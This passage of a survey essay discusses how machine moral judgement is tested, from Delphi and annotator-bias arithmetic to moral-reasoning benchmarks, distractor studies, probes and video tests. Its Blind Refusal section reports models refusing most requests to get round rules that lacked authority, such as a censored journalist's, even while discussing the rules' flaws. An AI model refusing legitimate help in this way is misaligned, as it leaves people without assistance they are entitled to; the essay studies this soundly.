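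The researchers also built a hybrid system that added moral principles to Delphi. It broke each situation into parts, collected Delphi's judgements of the parts, and added verdicts from the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral rules, such as not to kill. It then looked for the largest set of these verdicts with the fewest contradictions and took a majority vote within that set. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult questions from the public and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. But the researchers measured both results against crowdworkers' judgements, so if one of Gert's rules had corrected a mistake that most crowdworkers made, the correction would have counted as an error.

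Delphi is now mainly of historical interest, since people put their moral questions to general-purpose models. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes two results that show these models' progress. GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings, and participants in another study judged GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly better than an expert ethicist's. Neither study repeated Delphi's test, on which GPT-3.5 had scored 79.4%. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the ratings match, since a model that gave every act exactly twice the score people gave it would have a correlation of 1.

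### "This is wrong" and "people call this wrong"

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), an early account of Delphi, distinguishes the descriptive claim that people think abandoning babies is bad from the prescriptive claim that it is bad, and calls Delphi's approach descriptive. Talat, Blix and colleagues reply in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022) that a system which outputs moral judgements can't avoid being prescriptive. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a similar criticism, that Delphi's developers blurred the distinction by presenting the system as a future source of moral judgement.

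Delphi's training supports the developers' view, because it made the crowdworkers' answers more probable, and the probabilities Delphi learned are therefore best understood as predictions about crowdworkers. Its output supports the critics, because "it's wrong" contains no reference to crowdworkers and most users will read it as a verdict on the act. Whether Delphi's answers are treated as predictions or verdicts affects what counts as good data. Talat and colleagues point out that an accurate description of a population should include conflicting judgements, but someone trying to find out what is wrong can't accept both sides of a contradiction. Jiang and colleagues now say that they don't necessarily endorse the judgements in the Norm Bank and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions.

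Even as a description of people's moral views, Delphi's output has limits. The crowdworkers were mostly educated white Americans, and *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023) audited the system on political questions that divide Americans. Some of the judgements also weren't about morality. Delphi labelled drinking soy milk as bad for someone with a soy allergy, which is good medical advice but doesn't criticize anyone's conduct.

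The difference between what people call wrong and what is wrong is clearest when a majority is mistaken. Talat and colleagues mention prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe. A tester could describe a town where nine in ten residents approve of slashing a Roma family's tyres, then ask whether the residents would call it wrong and whether it is wrong. The residents' approval should change the answer to the first question but not the second, since the car isn't theirs. A model that answered both correctly would be distinguishing the two questions, but it might still be using "wrong" to mean whatever people outside the town call wrong.

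### What the word "wrong" refers to

A model's verdict is about wrongness only if its word "wrong" refers to wrongness. The model might borrow that reference from people, by *deference*. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms, because he used it to mean whatever the experts meant. However, deference may require intending to use a word as other speakers do, and Talat and colleagues endorse the view that language models have no communicative intentions. Deference also doesn't explain how people's own word "wrong" came to refer to anything.

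Richard Boyd's answer is *causal regulation*. Roughly, a word refers to the property that regulates how people use it, so that over time what they say using the word tends to become true of that property. People's use of "water" responded to H₂O long before anyone knew the formula. If our use of "wrong" responds in the same way to some natural property of actions, then "wrong" refers to that property. This theory suits language models quite well, because the property would affect what people write, which in turn affects how a model uses the word.

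Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment against this theory in the early 1990s. On Moral Twin Earth, people use the word "wrong" much as we do, to criticise each other and to decide what not to do. Suppose our use of it depends on whether an act makes people worse off overall, and theirs depends on whether it breaks certain rules about how to treat individuals. We say pushing the large man off the footbridge is not wrong, and they say it is. If causal regulation fixes reference, the two words refer to different properties and both statements can be true, as when one person says a bank is muddy and another, thinking of a building, says it isn't. Horgan and Timmons think this can't be right, because we and the Twin Earthers would plainly disagree about what to do to the man.

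Theories of *conceptual role* explain the disagreement better. On these theories, a word means "wrong" because of its role in thinking and acting. In particular, someone who judges that an act would be wrong is committed to not doing it. People on both planets use the word in this role, so they are arguing about the same thing. But we can't tell from the role alone which property the word picks out, or which planet has the correct view.

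We can extend the test to machines by training one model on text from Earth and another on text from Moral Twin Earth. If causal regulation is enough, the models' conflicting verdicts on the footbridge could both be true, which is as hard to accept as it was for people. If conceptual role matters, we have to look at what the models do with their verdicts. Delphi took no actions for its verdicts to guide. When a team that included some of Delphi's developers used it to steer an agent in a text-based game away from harmful actions, its "wrong" began to play a little of the word's usual role. A tester could likewise check whether an agent that calls deception wrong avoids deceiving customers when nobody has asked for a moral verdict.

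Deference seems the most promising account for present models, if it doesn't require intentions they lack. On this account, the two models disagree whenever the people they learned from disagree. It also means people can be mistaken about the thing their word refers to, and a model that borrowed the word can repeat their mistake.

### Five annotators and a shared bias

Talat and colleagues contrast Delphi with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close to the true weight. They think it is a mistake to treat morality in the same way, because moral questions, unlike the ox's weight, have no answer that we can check. A realist could reply that moral questions may have answers even if nobody can check them. But averaging worked for the ox because some people guessed too high and others too low, and it doesn't remove an error that most people share.

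A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each act is either wrong or not, and that five annotators judge it independently. On 90% of cases, each annotator is right with probability 0.8. On the other 10%, a bias they share lowers this to 0.2. The majority's verdict becomes the label. On an unbiased case, the probability that at least three of the five are right is

10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.9421.

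On a biased case the probabilities are reversed, so the majority is right only 1 − 0.9421 = 0.0579 of the time. Overall, the labels are right with probability

0.9 × 0.9421 + 0.1 × 0.0579 = 0.854.

| Annotators per case | Unbiased cases labelled correctly | Biased cases labelled correctly | All cases labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 74% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 85.4% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 89.1% |
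| 101 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | Just under 90% |

More annotators bring the total closer to 90% but never past it, and they make the labels on the biased cases worse.

An accuracy score doesn't reveal any of this if the test uses the same kind of labels. A model that reproduced every label from the five annotators would score 100%, although it would be right only 85.4% of the time. It would outscore a model that was always right, which would get 85.4%.

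Looking for disagreement among the annotators doesn't help either. For some of their tests, Jiang and colleagues reported separately on the questions where all five annotators agreed, which is a sensible way to set aside ambiguous cases. But in this example, all five agree on about a third of the unbiased cases and on the same share of the biased ones, and when they do, the label is right only about 90% of the time.

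These numbers are invented, but people and language models do share biases. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Road Rage Against the Machine* that both are biased towards blaming driverless cars. If annotators with this bias labelled descriptions of road accidents, a model that shared it would score higher as a result.

### Filtering intuitions first

Another approach is to improve people's judgements before a machine learns from them. In *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024) propose a way to filter those judgements when deciding which values AI systems should have. They leave for later how to build those values into a system, for example by training a model on the filtered judgements.

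Cecchini and colleagues want researchers to collect moral intuitions, meaning moral judgements that come automatically and with confidence, from people in many social groups and countries, using controlled experiments designed to reduce bias. Researchers might warn participants that the wording of a problem can mislead them, ask them to consider the opposite answer, or show them pictures of admired people from stereotyped groups. They would then look for principles and arguments that support the intuitions, and expose these to criticism from other researchers. Some unbiased intuitions with good reasons behind them would still conflict, and Cecchini and colleagues would leave those conflicts to politics.

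This filter addresses the right problem, since it tries to correct shared errors instead of outvoting them. But it has to make most people right about the cases that most of them got wrong. If it raised the annotators' probability of being right on the biased cases from 0.2 to 0.4, labels from five annotators would be right 88.0% of the time, and the figure would settle at 90% as more annotators were added. If it raised the probability to 0.6, five annotators would reach 91.6%, and the figure would approach 100% as more were added. Cecchini and colleagues cite evidence that the pictures, for example, weaken implicit prejudice, but it would take further evidence to show that they correct people's moral verdicts.

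Confidence is also a doubtful guide. Cecchini and colleagues think confident judgements represent people's core values, and prefer them partly because people tend to keep them over time. But people can hold a prejudice confidently all their lives.

The hardest problem is knowing what to filter out. Cecchini and colleagues admit that their method assumes some moral norms, such as respect for human dignity, but argue that no method could be entirely neutral. That seems right, and assuming such norms is enough to filter out prejudices we already recognise, but it doesn't help with those we haven't noticed. An experimenter in a slave-owning society who asked only slave owners could have removed every effect of wording and still collected confident intuitions in favour of slavery.

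Asking the slaves as well would have helped her more than any warning about wording. If only two of the five annotators in the example share the bias, and the other three are right on the biased cases with probability 0.8, the majority labels those cases correctly 65.4% of the time instead of 5.8%. So recruiting people with different biases is better than recruiting more people with the same one. Cecchini and colleagues' plan to compare intuitions across social groups may therefore be more valuable than their techniques for correcting individuals.

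Even good filtering does not resolve the conflicts they assign to politics. They suggest, for instance, that the United States might let companies use personal data unless customers opted out, while the European Union might allow it only if customers opted in. Even if this is a fair way to make policy, a model that learned from the outcome would learn what each place had decided and would still need some other way to tell whether either had treated its customers wrongly.

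## Tests on written cases

Delphi's developers scored it by how often it agreed with crowdworkers, and a model can do well on such a test without detecting what makes an act wrong. Since 2025, researchers have run narrower tests of whether a language model identifies the morally relevant facts in a written case, and whether its answer changes with those facts and not with others. The results conflict, largely because the tests measured different things.

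### Facts buried in detail

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues first gave 12 short cases from published collections to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since overtaken all six. For each case, a model answered one question on each of the paper's five dimensions of moral competence. For one of these questions, it divided 100 points among the morally relevant features by importance. Twenty-two people answered the same questions, and the researchers picked the best human answer to each case. Another 590 people then compared answers in pairs and chose the better one on each dimension.

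The researchers turned these choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every system a strength β such that

P(raters prefer i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)).

The human answers were the baseline, with a score of zero. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, which means raters would be expected to prefer its list to a person's about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than the people on any dimension.

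A second experiment used 12 cases from an unpublished collection, which the models could not have read. GPT-4o rewrote the cases without morally loaded words and with the relevant facts set among irrelevant details. Three of the six models did significantly worse than the people at finding the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.14 to −0.35, or from winning about 53% of comparisons with a person to about 41%. But no model was significantly worse than the people at giving reasons for the features it had listed, or at reaching a conclusion from them. Kilov and colleagues infer that the writers of published cases have already done the hardest part of the task by leaving out what doesn't matter.

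That is plausible, but too much changed between the experiments to be sure. The later one used new cases, removed the loaded words and added irrelevant details, so the models may have done better the first time because those cases were in their training data. Testing the models on the new cases with and without the details would separate these explanations. The comparison was also fairly demanding, since it set each model's first answer against the best of several human answers.

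The raters may be a bigger problem. The second experiment included professional philosophers, and their answers did no better than the public's on any dimension. Perhaps philosophers are no better at this than anyone else, or perhaps members of the public can't reliably recognise a better moral analysis, in which case their ranking of the models is also in doubt. On average, 73% of the people who judged a given pair sided with the majority, which is not far above the average of about 64% expected if eight people chose at random.

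### Cinnamon rolls and picnics

A cleaner way to study irrelevant detail is to keep the case and add the detail. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, took their inspiration from psychology experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. They put a short story before each case, such as one about a pleasant picnic, a foul smell or getting ready for work. Then came a choice, for example between helping the victim of a hit-and-run and ignoring him. If the model gives probability p(f) to the action that follows a common moral rule and p(v) to the one that violates it, its score is

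p(f) / (p(f) + p(v)).

In cases with an obvious answer, unpleasant stories lowered this score by more than 30% on average for one model, Llama 3.2 3B.

However, Llama 3.2 3B is a very small model, and pleasant and neutral stories also lowered its score, so it may have been confused by the extra text rather than swayed by the unpleasantness. The stories made no significant difference when GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, judged other people's everyday behaviour. The models choosing between actions also had to answer at once with "A" or "B", so they had no chance to set the story aside.

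Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) followed *Discerning What Matters* with *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, which tested newer models with reasoning switched on and found much less interference. They had GPT-5.4 write several thousand cases and kept 1,000, covering five kinds of moral concern (harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) in settings from friendships to the treatment of outsiders. They then added one of Shaw and colleagues' stories, some irrelevant details, or an unrelated earlier conversation. Two experts checked 30 of the cases with extra details and agreed almost completely that the details were irrelevant. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the additions.

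To compare two lists without human judges, the researchers used another network that turns a text into a vector of 4,096 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They measured the similarity of two texts as the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. They matched every feature in one list with the most similar feature in the other and averaged the results. Lists for the same case with and without distractors had an average similarity between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, so changing the case changed a model's list far more than adding a distractor did.

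The *number* of features did change significantly in most of the comparisons. The researchers think that the models were dividing up the same moral content differently, but they concede that their measure may be too coarse to pick up real moral shifts. A small calculation suggests that they are right to worry. Suppose a model lists ten features of a tyre-slashing, one of which is that the neighbour asked for it. After reading about a picnic, it lists the other nine again, word for word, and leaves that one out. Nine features match perfectly, and the tenth has a best match of, say, 0.6. The average is then

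(9 × 1 + 0.6) / 10 = 0.96,

and it is 1 in the other direction, because every feature in the shorter list has a perfect match. So a model could lose the fact that reverses the verdict and still score higher than any of the eight real models.

Kilov and colleagues did check that their measure can register failure. They ran the test on Qwen2.5 0.5B, a model far smaller than any of the eight, and several of its scores fell to about the level of unrelated cases or below. That shows that the measure detects a collapse, but not that it would detect one important omission. They also point out that a model with a single vague list for every case would seem perfectly stable. (Their comparison with unrelated cases gives some protection here, since such a model's lists for unrelated cases would be just as similar.)

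The results of the two distractor studies may be compatible. Shaw and colleagues measured choices, whereas Kilov and colleagues measured lists of features. After reading about a foul smell, a model could list the same features but weigh them differently when it chooses. Testing this would require collecting both choices and lists from the same models on the same cases.

### Marking against a rubric

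None of these methods shows whether a list of features is a good one. To assess that, *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy, most of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care, and the user wonders whether to force it down. In another, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending its reporting rules.

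Each criterion has a weight from +3, for something critically important, to −3, for something a good answer must avoid. A language model reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The score is in effect

100 × (weight of the criteria satisfied) / (total weight),

where the weights count as positive numbers, and an answer satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding what it describes.

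Here is a rubric, invented for illustration, for the case in which kidnappers are about to use the neighbour's car. A good answer should

- notice that the car belongs to someone who hasn't agreed to the damage (+2),
- compare the damage with the danger to the victim (+3),
- consider a less destructive way of stopping the car (+3),
- mention that the man may owe his neighbour new tyres (+1), and
- not recommend attacking the neighbour (−3).

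The criteria have a total weight of 12. An answer that meets all of them except looking for a less destructive way earns 9 of the 12 and scores 75. A blank answer scores 25 because it doesn't recommend attacking anyone.

In *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues mainly graded the text that models produce while working towards an answer. Averaged over 14 models, this text satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 53% of those about identifying relevant considerations and 48% of those about explaining how the considerations bear on one another. Some of the 81% may require no moral reasoning, like the blank page's score of 25. A model's score for moral reasoning was almost unrelated to its scores on tests of mathematics and programming.

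It matters a great deal whether graders mark a model's working or its final answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's working met only 32% of the criteria for identifying considerations, the lowest share of any model. But when other researchers graded the final answers of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro's came top, with an overall score of 75. Chiu and colleagues note that companies often release only a summary of a model's working, so the low mark may reflect the summary more than what the model had considered.

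### Are the rubrics too strict?

The researchers who graded those final answers were Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*. Strong models score only about 60 to 75 on final answers, and Zhu and Lazar think that the test is mostly to blame. (Lazar was a co-author of both studies by Kilov and colleagues, the discouraging one and the encouraging one, so this is partly a research group revising its own view.)

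Zhu and Lazar first object that the comparison is unfair. The experts had to write down everything a good answer might include, while the models only had to answer the question, and a good answer needn't mention every relevant point. So Zhu and Lazar had models write rubrics too, for 100 of the cases. An automated judge then decided how much of the experts' rubric each model's rubric covered.

| Model | Share of experts' rubric that the model's rubric covered | Score for an ordinary answer |
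|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

The first three are large commercial models and the last three are small, older ones. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know which considerations matter. But it's odd that Mistral 7B beats Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that Llama 3.2 3B, which a story about a bad smell could deter from helping, comes so close to both. Another explanation is that a long enough list of fairly general points will cover most of what an expert would write. Strong models score about 15 points higher than weak ones on ordinary answers but nearly the same on rubric-writing, so doing well at rubric-writing isn't much of an achievement.

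The models' rubrics also contained 5,748 points that the experts had missed, while the experts' rubrics contained 2,542 that the models had missed. About four-fifths of the difference consists of advice about framing and humility, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or distinguishing fact from assumption. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some people won't count such advice as moral considerations. The two sides missed nearly equal numbers of points about harms and benefits.

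Their other objection is that many criteria are worded too narrowly. Under *MoReBench*'s instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include, without requiring one particular line of argument. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 44% of the experts' criteria as too narrow by that standard and rewrote them. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

This does show that the original scores depended heavily on wording. But more general criteria are usually easier to meet, so the scores were almost bound to rise, and we can't tell from the rise whether the old criteria were too strict or the new ones are too lax. Under the new criteria, Gemma 3 4B, another small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9.

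Chiu and colleagues had experts write deliberately poor, middling and good pieces of reasoning about 30 of the cases, and these received significantly different scores under the original rubrics. The same pieces could be scored again with the rewritten rubrics. Zhu and Lazar's higher scores deserve to be taken seriously if the rewritten rubrics still separate the poor pieces from the good, but not if the poor ones now score 85 too.

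Zhu and Lazar say that without a human comparison nobody can tell whether 60% is good or bad. The closest available comparison is the experts' good pieces on the same 30 cases, which averaged only 53 to 55 by the benchmark's own formula. This suggests that a score of 70 is not a sign of moral incompetence. It doesn't show that the models reason better than the experts, because the experts' pieces were about 500 words long and longer answers tend to meet more criteria.

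### Preferences that should rise in steps

Tests with distractors check whether answers change when they shouldn't. A judge that tracks right and wrong must also change its answer when it should, and by more when the difference is greater. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested something close to this in *Incoherent Values?* (2026). An earlier study by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues claimed that more capable models have more coherent values, because their choices between pairs of outcomes fit a single scale of preference. Ajayi and colleagues doubted that this was enough to show coherence. If you really prefer one outcome to another, you should normally still prefer it after it gets better.

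They took outcomes from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 turn each into a ladder of seven versions, from the least to the most worth choosing. To invent an example, people might be able to criticise their government safely at home, then among friends, then in a local newspaper, and so on up to national television. After several rounds of checking, they kept 100 ladders. Each model then chose between every rung and each of 30 outcomes that were not on the ladder, 20 times per pair. If p₁ is how often the model chooses the lowest rung over a particular outcome, and p₇ how often it chooses the highest, a model with coherent preferences should satisfy

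p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇.

When models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the higher one 97.3% of the time. But across 16 models and settings, only 59.5% of the sequences kept the right order all the way up. So a model might prefer free speech on television to free speech in the newspaper, and free speech in the newspaper to a new public library, but then prefer the library to free speech on television.

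Reasoning before answering helped several models. GPT-5.4, for example, kept the order in 41.3% of sequences without reasoning and 58.6% with it. Larger models did not always do better, since the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini outperformed GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning. With reasoning, models averaged 89% on outcomes about lives and species but only 39% on those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people disagree more about freedom and religion, and that the models reproduce the contradictions in what people have written.

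The condition is severe in one way, because a single dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure, even when the general trend is clearly upwards. It is lenient in another, because a model that ignores the rungs altogether gives a flat sequence, which passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 80.1%, but its average curve was notably flat, and the researchers could detect a reliable trend in only 58% of its sequences, compared with 77% for the models as a whole. Some of its apparent coherence may therefore be indifference to the rungs. (A flat sequence can be reasonable, if the other outcome is far better or far worse than anything on the ladder.)

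These are preferences between outcomes, not verdicts on actions, but the method would transfer easily. A model could say whether each of a series of increasingly serious acts is worse than stealing a bicycle: scratching a neighbour's car, slashing one of its tyres, slashing all four, and setting the car on fire. It's hard to say exactly where the theft belongs in the series, but nobody who understands the matter would rank it as both worse than burning the car and less bad than scratching it.

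### Rules that have lost their authority

Some changes in the facts should cancel a reason altogether, as coercion may cancel the reason to keep a promise. The reason to follow a rule can also be cancelled, and *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models detect this. The researchers used an AI system to write 1,290 requests for help in getting round a rule. In some cases whoever imposed the rule had no right to do so. In others the rule was unjust, absurd or unfairly applied, or it was a good rule but the user had a compelling reason to break it. One user, for example, was a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. The researchers screened out cases in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, and included some perfectly good rules for comparison.

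Eighteen versions of models from seven companies refused 75.4% of the time to help users break rules that did not deserve obedience. In 57.5% of cases, the models engaged with the rule's flaws or with the user's reason for breaking it. If both figures cover the same responses, then in at least 32.9% of them (75.4 + 57.5 − 100) the models discussed why the rule might not bind the user but still refused to help.

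A model may refuse without judging that breaking the rule would be wrong, though. It may be following its developer's policy, and it has only the user's word for what happened. A tenant who says that his landlord's rule discriminates against families may be telling the truth, or he may have failed to mention that he caused a flood. Some caution makes sense in a system that talks to millions of strangers. How blind the refusals are also depends on how the models treat good rules. A model that always refused to help break a good rule, but refused three-quarters of the time when the rule was bad, would be distinguishing between them to some extent.

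Even so, Pattison and colleagues have found something that tests of stated reasoning miss. If a model can explain that a censor has no authority over a journalist, but this makes no difference to what it does, its explanation is poor evidence that the consideration guides its behaviour. It would be useful to ask the same models whether the journalist would be *acting wrongly*. If they say no and still refuse, their verdicts may be sound but fail to guide what they do.

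### From performance to competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a *Nature* paper by Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence, which requires an answer to rest on the morally relevant considerations. A rubric score measures performance but doesn't establish competence. An answer earns points for mentioning that the car is the neighbour's, even if the model mentions owners whenever it discusses cars and would have reached the same verdict if the car had no owner.

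To infer competence from performance, researchers have to change the considerations in a case and see whether the answers change as they should. Distractors do half of this by changing details that shouldn't matter, and ladders come closer to doing the other half, which is changing details that should. No study described so far does both with verdicts on actions, as the variants of the tyre case would require.

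A more basic difficulty is deciding which verdicts are right. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral abilities of language models between 2020 and 2025. In 52 of them, or 75%, researchers compared the model's verdicts with a supposedly correct answer, usually from crowdworkers or experts. Only 28 papers tested whether verdicts were consistent, and 10 tested whether they were reasonable, that is, within the range of acceptable views. Three tested whether models could detect when they needed more information.

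Snoswell and colleagues think that scoring against correct answers is often a mistake. People reasonably disagree on many moral questions, so there is often no single right answer. They would rather assess whether verdicts are reasonable and consistent, and how good the reasoning behind them is.

The premise is true, but it doesn't quite support the conclusion. Reasonable people can disagree about a question that has an answer, as historians do about who wrote an anonymous pamphlet. Disagreement does show that a tester may not know the answer, which is a good reason not to mark a model down for giving a different one. But it isn't a reason to give up on correct answers everywhere. Hardly anyone thinks that slashing a neighbour's tyres for fun is permissible, and a model that answers otherwise should lose marks. Assessing reasonableness doesn't avoid the problem either, because someone has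 to decide which views are reasonable.

Travis LaCroix and Alexandra Sasha Luccioni go further and argue on metaethical grounds that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical a system is. They think researchers should talk about values instead, and say whose values they mean. The strength of this objection depends on which metaethical view is right. On the simplest expressivist view, an answer key records attitudes, so it is right to ask whose they are. On error theory, every claim in the key that an act is wrong is false. On a realist view, the key may be correct, so a benchmark is possible in principle. But the people who wrote the key have no independent way to check it, so nobody can tell how good the benchmark is.

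Tests of consistency don't need an answer key, but they still depend on moral judgement. Before anyone can say that a verdict should have stayed the same, someone has to decide that the picnic, or the colour of the car, is morally irrelevant. The two experts who approved the added details in Kilov and colleagues' 2026 study were in effect making that judgement. Relying on it is much safer than relying on a list of verdicts on dilemmas, since people who disagree about whether to lie for a friend will usually agree that the weather doesn't matter. It's less safe where people disagree about relevance itself, such as whether it matters that the victim is an animal or a foreigner.

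### Reading a model's internal states

Since written answers may not show what produced a verdict, researchers also look inside the models. Their simplest tool is a *probe*, a small statistical model that they train to read one piece of information from a language model's internal activity. A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and at each layer the text becomes lists of numbers. To build a probe for wrongness, a researcher would

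1. collect several thousand descriptions of acts and label each one "wrong" or "not wrong";
2. run them through the language model and record the list of numbers, h, at a chosen layer;
3. find a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, such that σ(w·h + b) is close to 1 for the acts labelled wrong and close to 0 for the others, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x); and
4. test the probe on descriptions that she had held back.

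If the probe does much better than chance on the new descriptions, the information is *linearly decodable*, which means that a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers is enough to recover it. The language model stays unchanged throughout.

According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), Karami and colleagues found in 2025 that a linear classifier can identify the kind of moral concern in a text from a model's internal activations, particularly those in the middle layers. Models may therefore learn moral categories from text without being taught them directly. But the paper also cites evidence that such representations can be brittle. Models endorse abstract principles but contradict them when judging particular cases, and they adapt their moral justifications to the user's apparent identity.

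A successful probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. A toy model with just two internal numbers makes the difference clear. Let s be 1 if the text says that a man slashes some tyres and 0 if it doesn't, and let c be 1 if the owner agreed and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model outputs "wrong" whenever

2s − 1 > 0.

A probe could read c with perfect accuracy and report that the model represents consent. But c doesn't appear in the formula, so the model condemns the slashing whether or not the owner agreed. It is the crude imitator again, with the decisive fact sitting unused inside it. Now suppose that it outputs "wrong" whenever

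2s − 2sc − 1 > 0.

The left side is 1 for a slashing without consent and −1 for one with consent, so this model gives the right verdict in both cases. The probe gives identical results for the two models.

You have to interfere with the two models to tell them apart. If you reset c from 1 to 0 while each model considers a slashing that the owner asked for, the first model's verdict stays the same and the second's changes from "not wrong" to "wrong". Researchers interfered with language models in a similar way when they erased grammatical number from them, and when they pushed Claude towards desperation. In a real model, the information may be spread over thousands of numbers that are also used for other things, so researchers would need to check that the interference hadn't just made the model worse at everything.

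If most of the descriptions labelled wrong contain words such as "stabbed" and "stole", the probe may have learned only to detect those words, just as vocabulary alone was enough to distinguish emotions in Barenholtz's study. The test descriptions should therefore include pairs that use nearly the same words but deserve opposite verdicts, such as a man slashing his neighbour's tyres and a man slashing his own.

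Even a probe that passed might be detecting what people *call* wrong, since people wrote the labels. The case of the town where most residents approve of slashing a Roma family's tyres would be a useful test of this too. If the probe classified the slashing as "not wrong", it would probably be detecting the model's estimate of local opinion.

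## Tests on images and video

Written cases leave out most irrelevant details, as Kilov and colleagues pointed out. Footage shows the man's shoes and the cat on the wall as well as the knife that slashes the tyres, but it doesn't show who owns the car. Anyone who judges from footage therefore has to pick out the relevant facts and notice which ones are missing. This makes footage a harder test than text. It is also a better test of moral perception, since Audi's witness also has only the scene in front of him.

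In the Cosmos Institute essay, Lazar writes that current systems appear to have the perceptual abilities earlier ones lacked. Results from tests on images and video are less favorable, though some of the scores are weaker evidence than they seem.

### From pixels to a verdict

Many *vision-language models*, which accept pictures as well as text, reach an answer in roughly four steps:

1. Software cuts the picture into small squares called patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a patch is a list of 768 numbers.
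2. An encoder turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through a series of layers, in which each patch's vector takes in information from the others. Early layers respond mostly to edges and textures, and later ones to things like tyres and hands. The encoder learns these features in training.
3. A small connecting network converts the vectors into the form that the language model uses for pieces of words.
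4. The language model processes the converted patches together with the user's question and generates an answer piece by piece.

For video, most systems repeat this with a series of still frames.

Developers often train the encoder by having it match pictures with their captions. If sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the vectors for picture i and caption j, training raises the probability

exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)

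that each picture goes with its own caption, where τ is a constant that works like temperature. Afterwards, a photograph of a slashed tyre and the words "a slashed tyre" have similar vectors. Pictures and text then have a *shared representation*.

Moral concepts could enter at several points. Captions contain words like "vandal" and "bully", so the encoder may learn features that are already partly evaluative. The language model adds what it learned about property and damage from text, and about which answers people like from raters.

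Jeong, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-shot Visual Commonsense Immorality Prediction*, trained a classifier on sentences that people had labelled as immoral or not, then tested it on pictures. This early system made fair predictions with only the shared representation to connect the pictures to its training on text. Larger collections of test pictures have followed. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes Moralise, with 2,528 real-world images labelled as morally wrong or not, and MM-MoralBench, with 4,640 synthetic pairs of pictures and text. According to *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026), Moralise also records whether the picture or the text mainly conveys the violation.

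If moral concepts enter only in the language model, the verdict is closer to Väyrynen's quick inference than to perception, and Faraci's demand for prior moral knowledge applies. But the language model receives vectors rather than a sentence, and this design doesn't require it to put the scene into words first. We can test how much that matters by replacing the picture with a description and checking whether the verdict changes.

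### Choosing from a menu

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 questions about 1,077 videos filmed by people wearing cameras. The questions concern norms of safety, privacy, personal space, politeness, cooperation, coordination and communication, so many are about manners more than morals. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the person wearing the camera has reason both to help and to keep a safe distance. The model has to choose the best of five possible next actions, choose the best justification, and mark every sensible action.

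An AI system produced the wrong options by altering the situation and proposing an action that would suit the altered version. A wrong option is therefore often right in a different situation, so the model being tested has to work out what is going on and can't just rule out the rude options.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right justification 53.7% of the time. People did so 92.4% of the time, and giving the same answer every time would have scored 25.3%. The models tested date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The human score is also slightly inflated, because Rezaei and colleagues rejected or repaired questions on which two annotators disagreed, which favoured questions that people tend to agree on.

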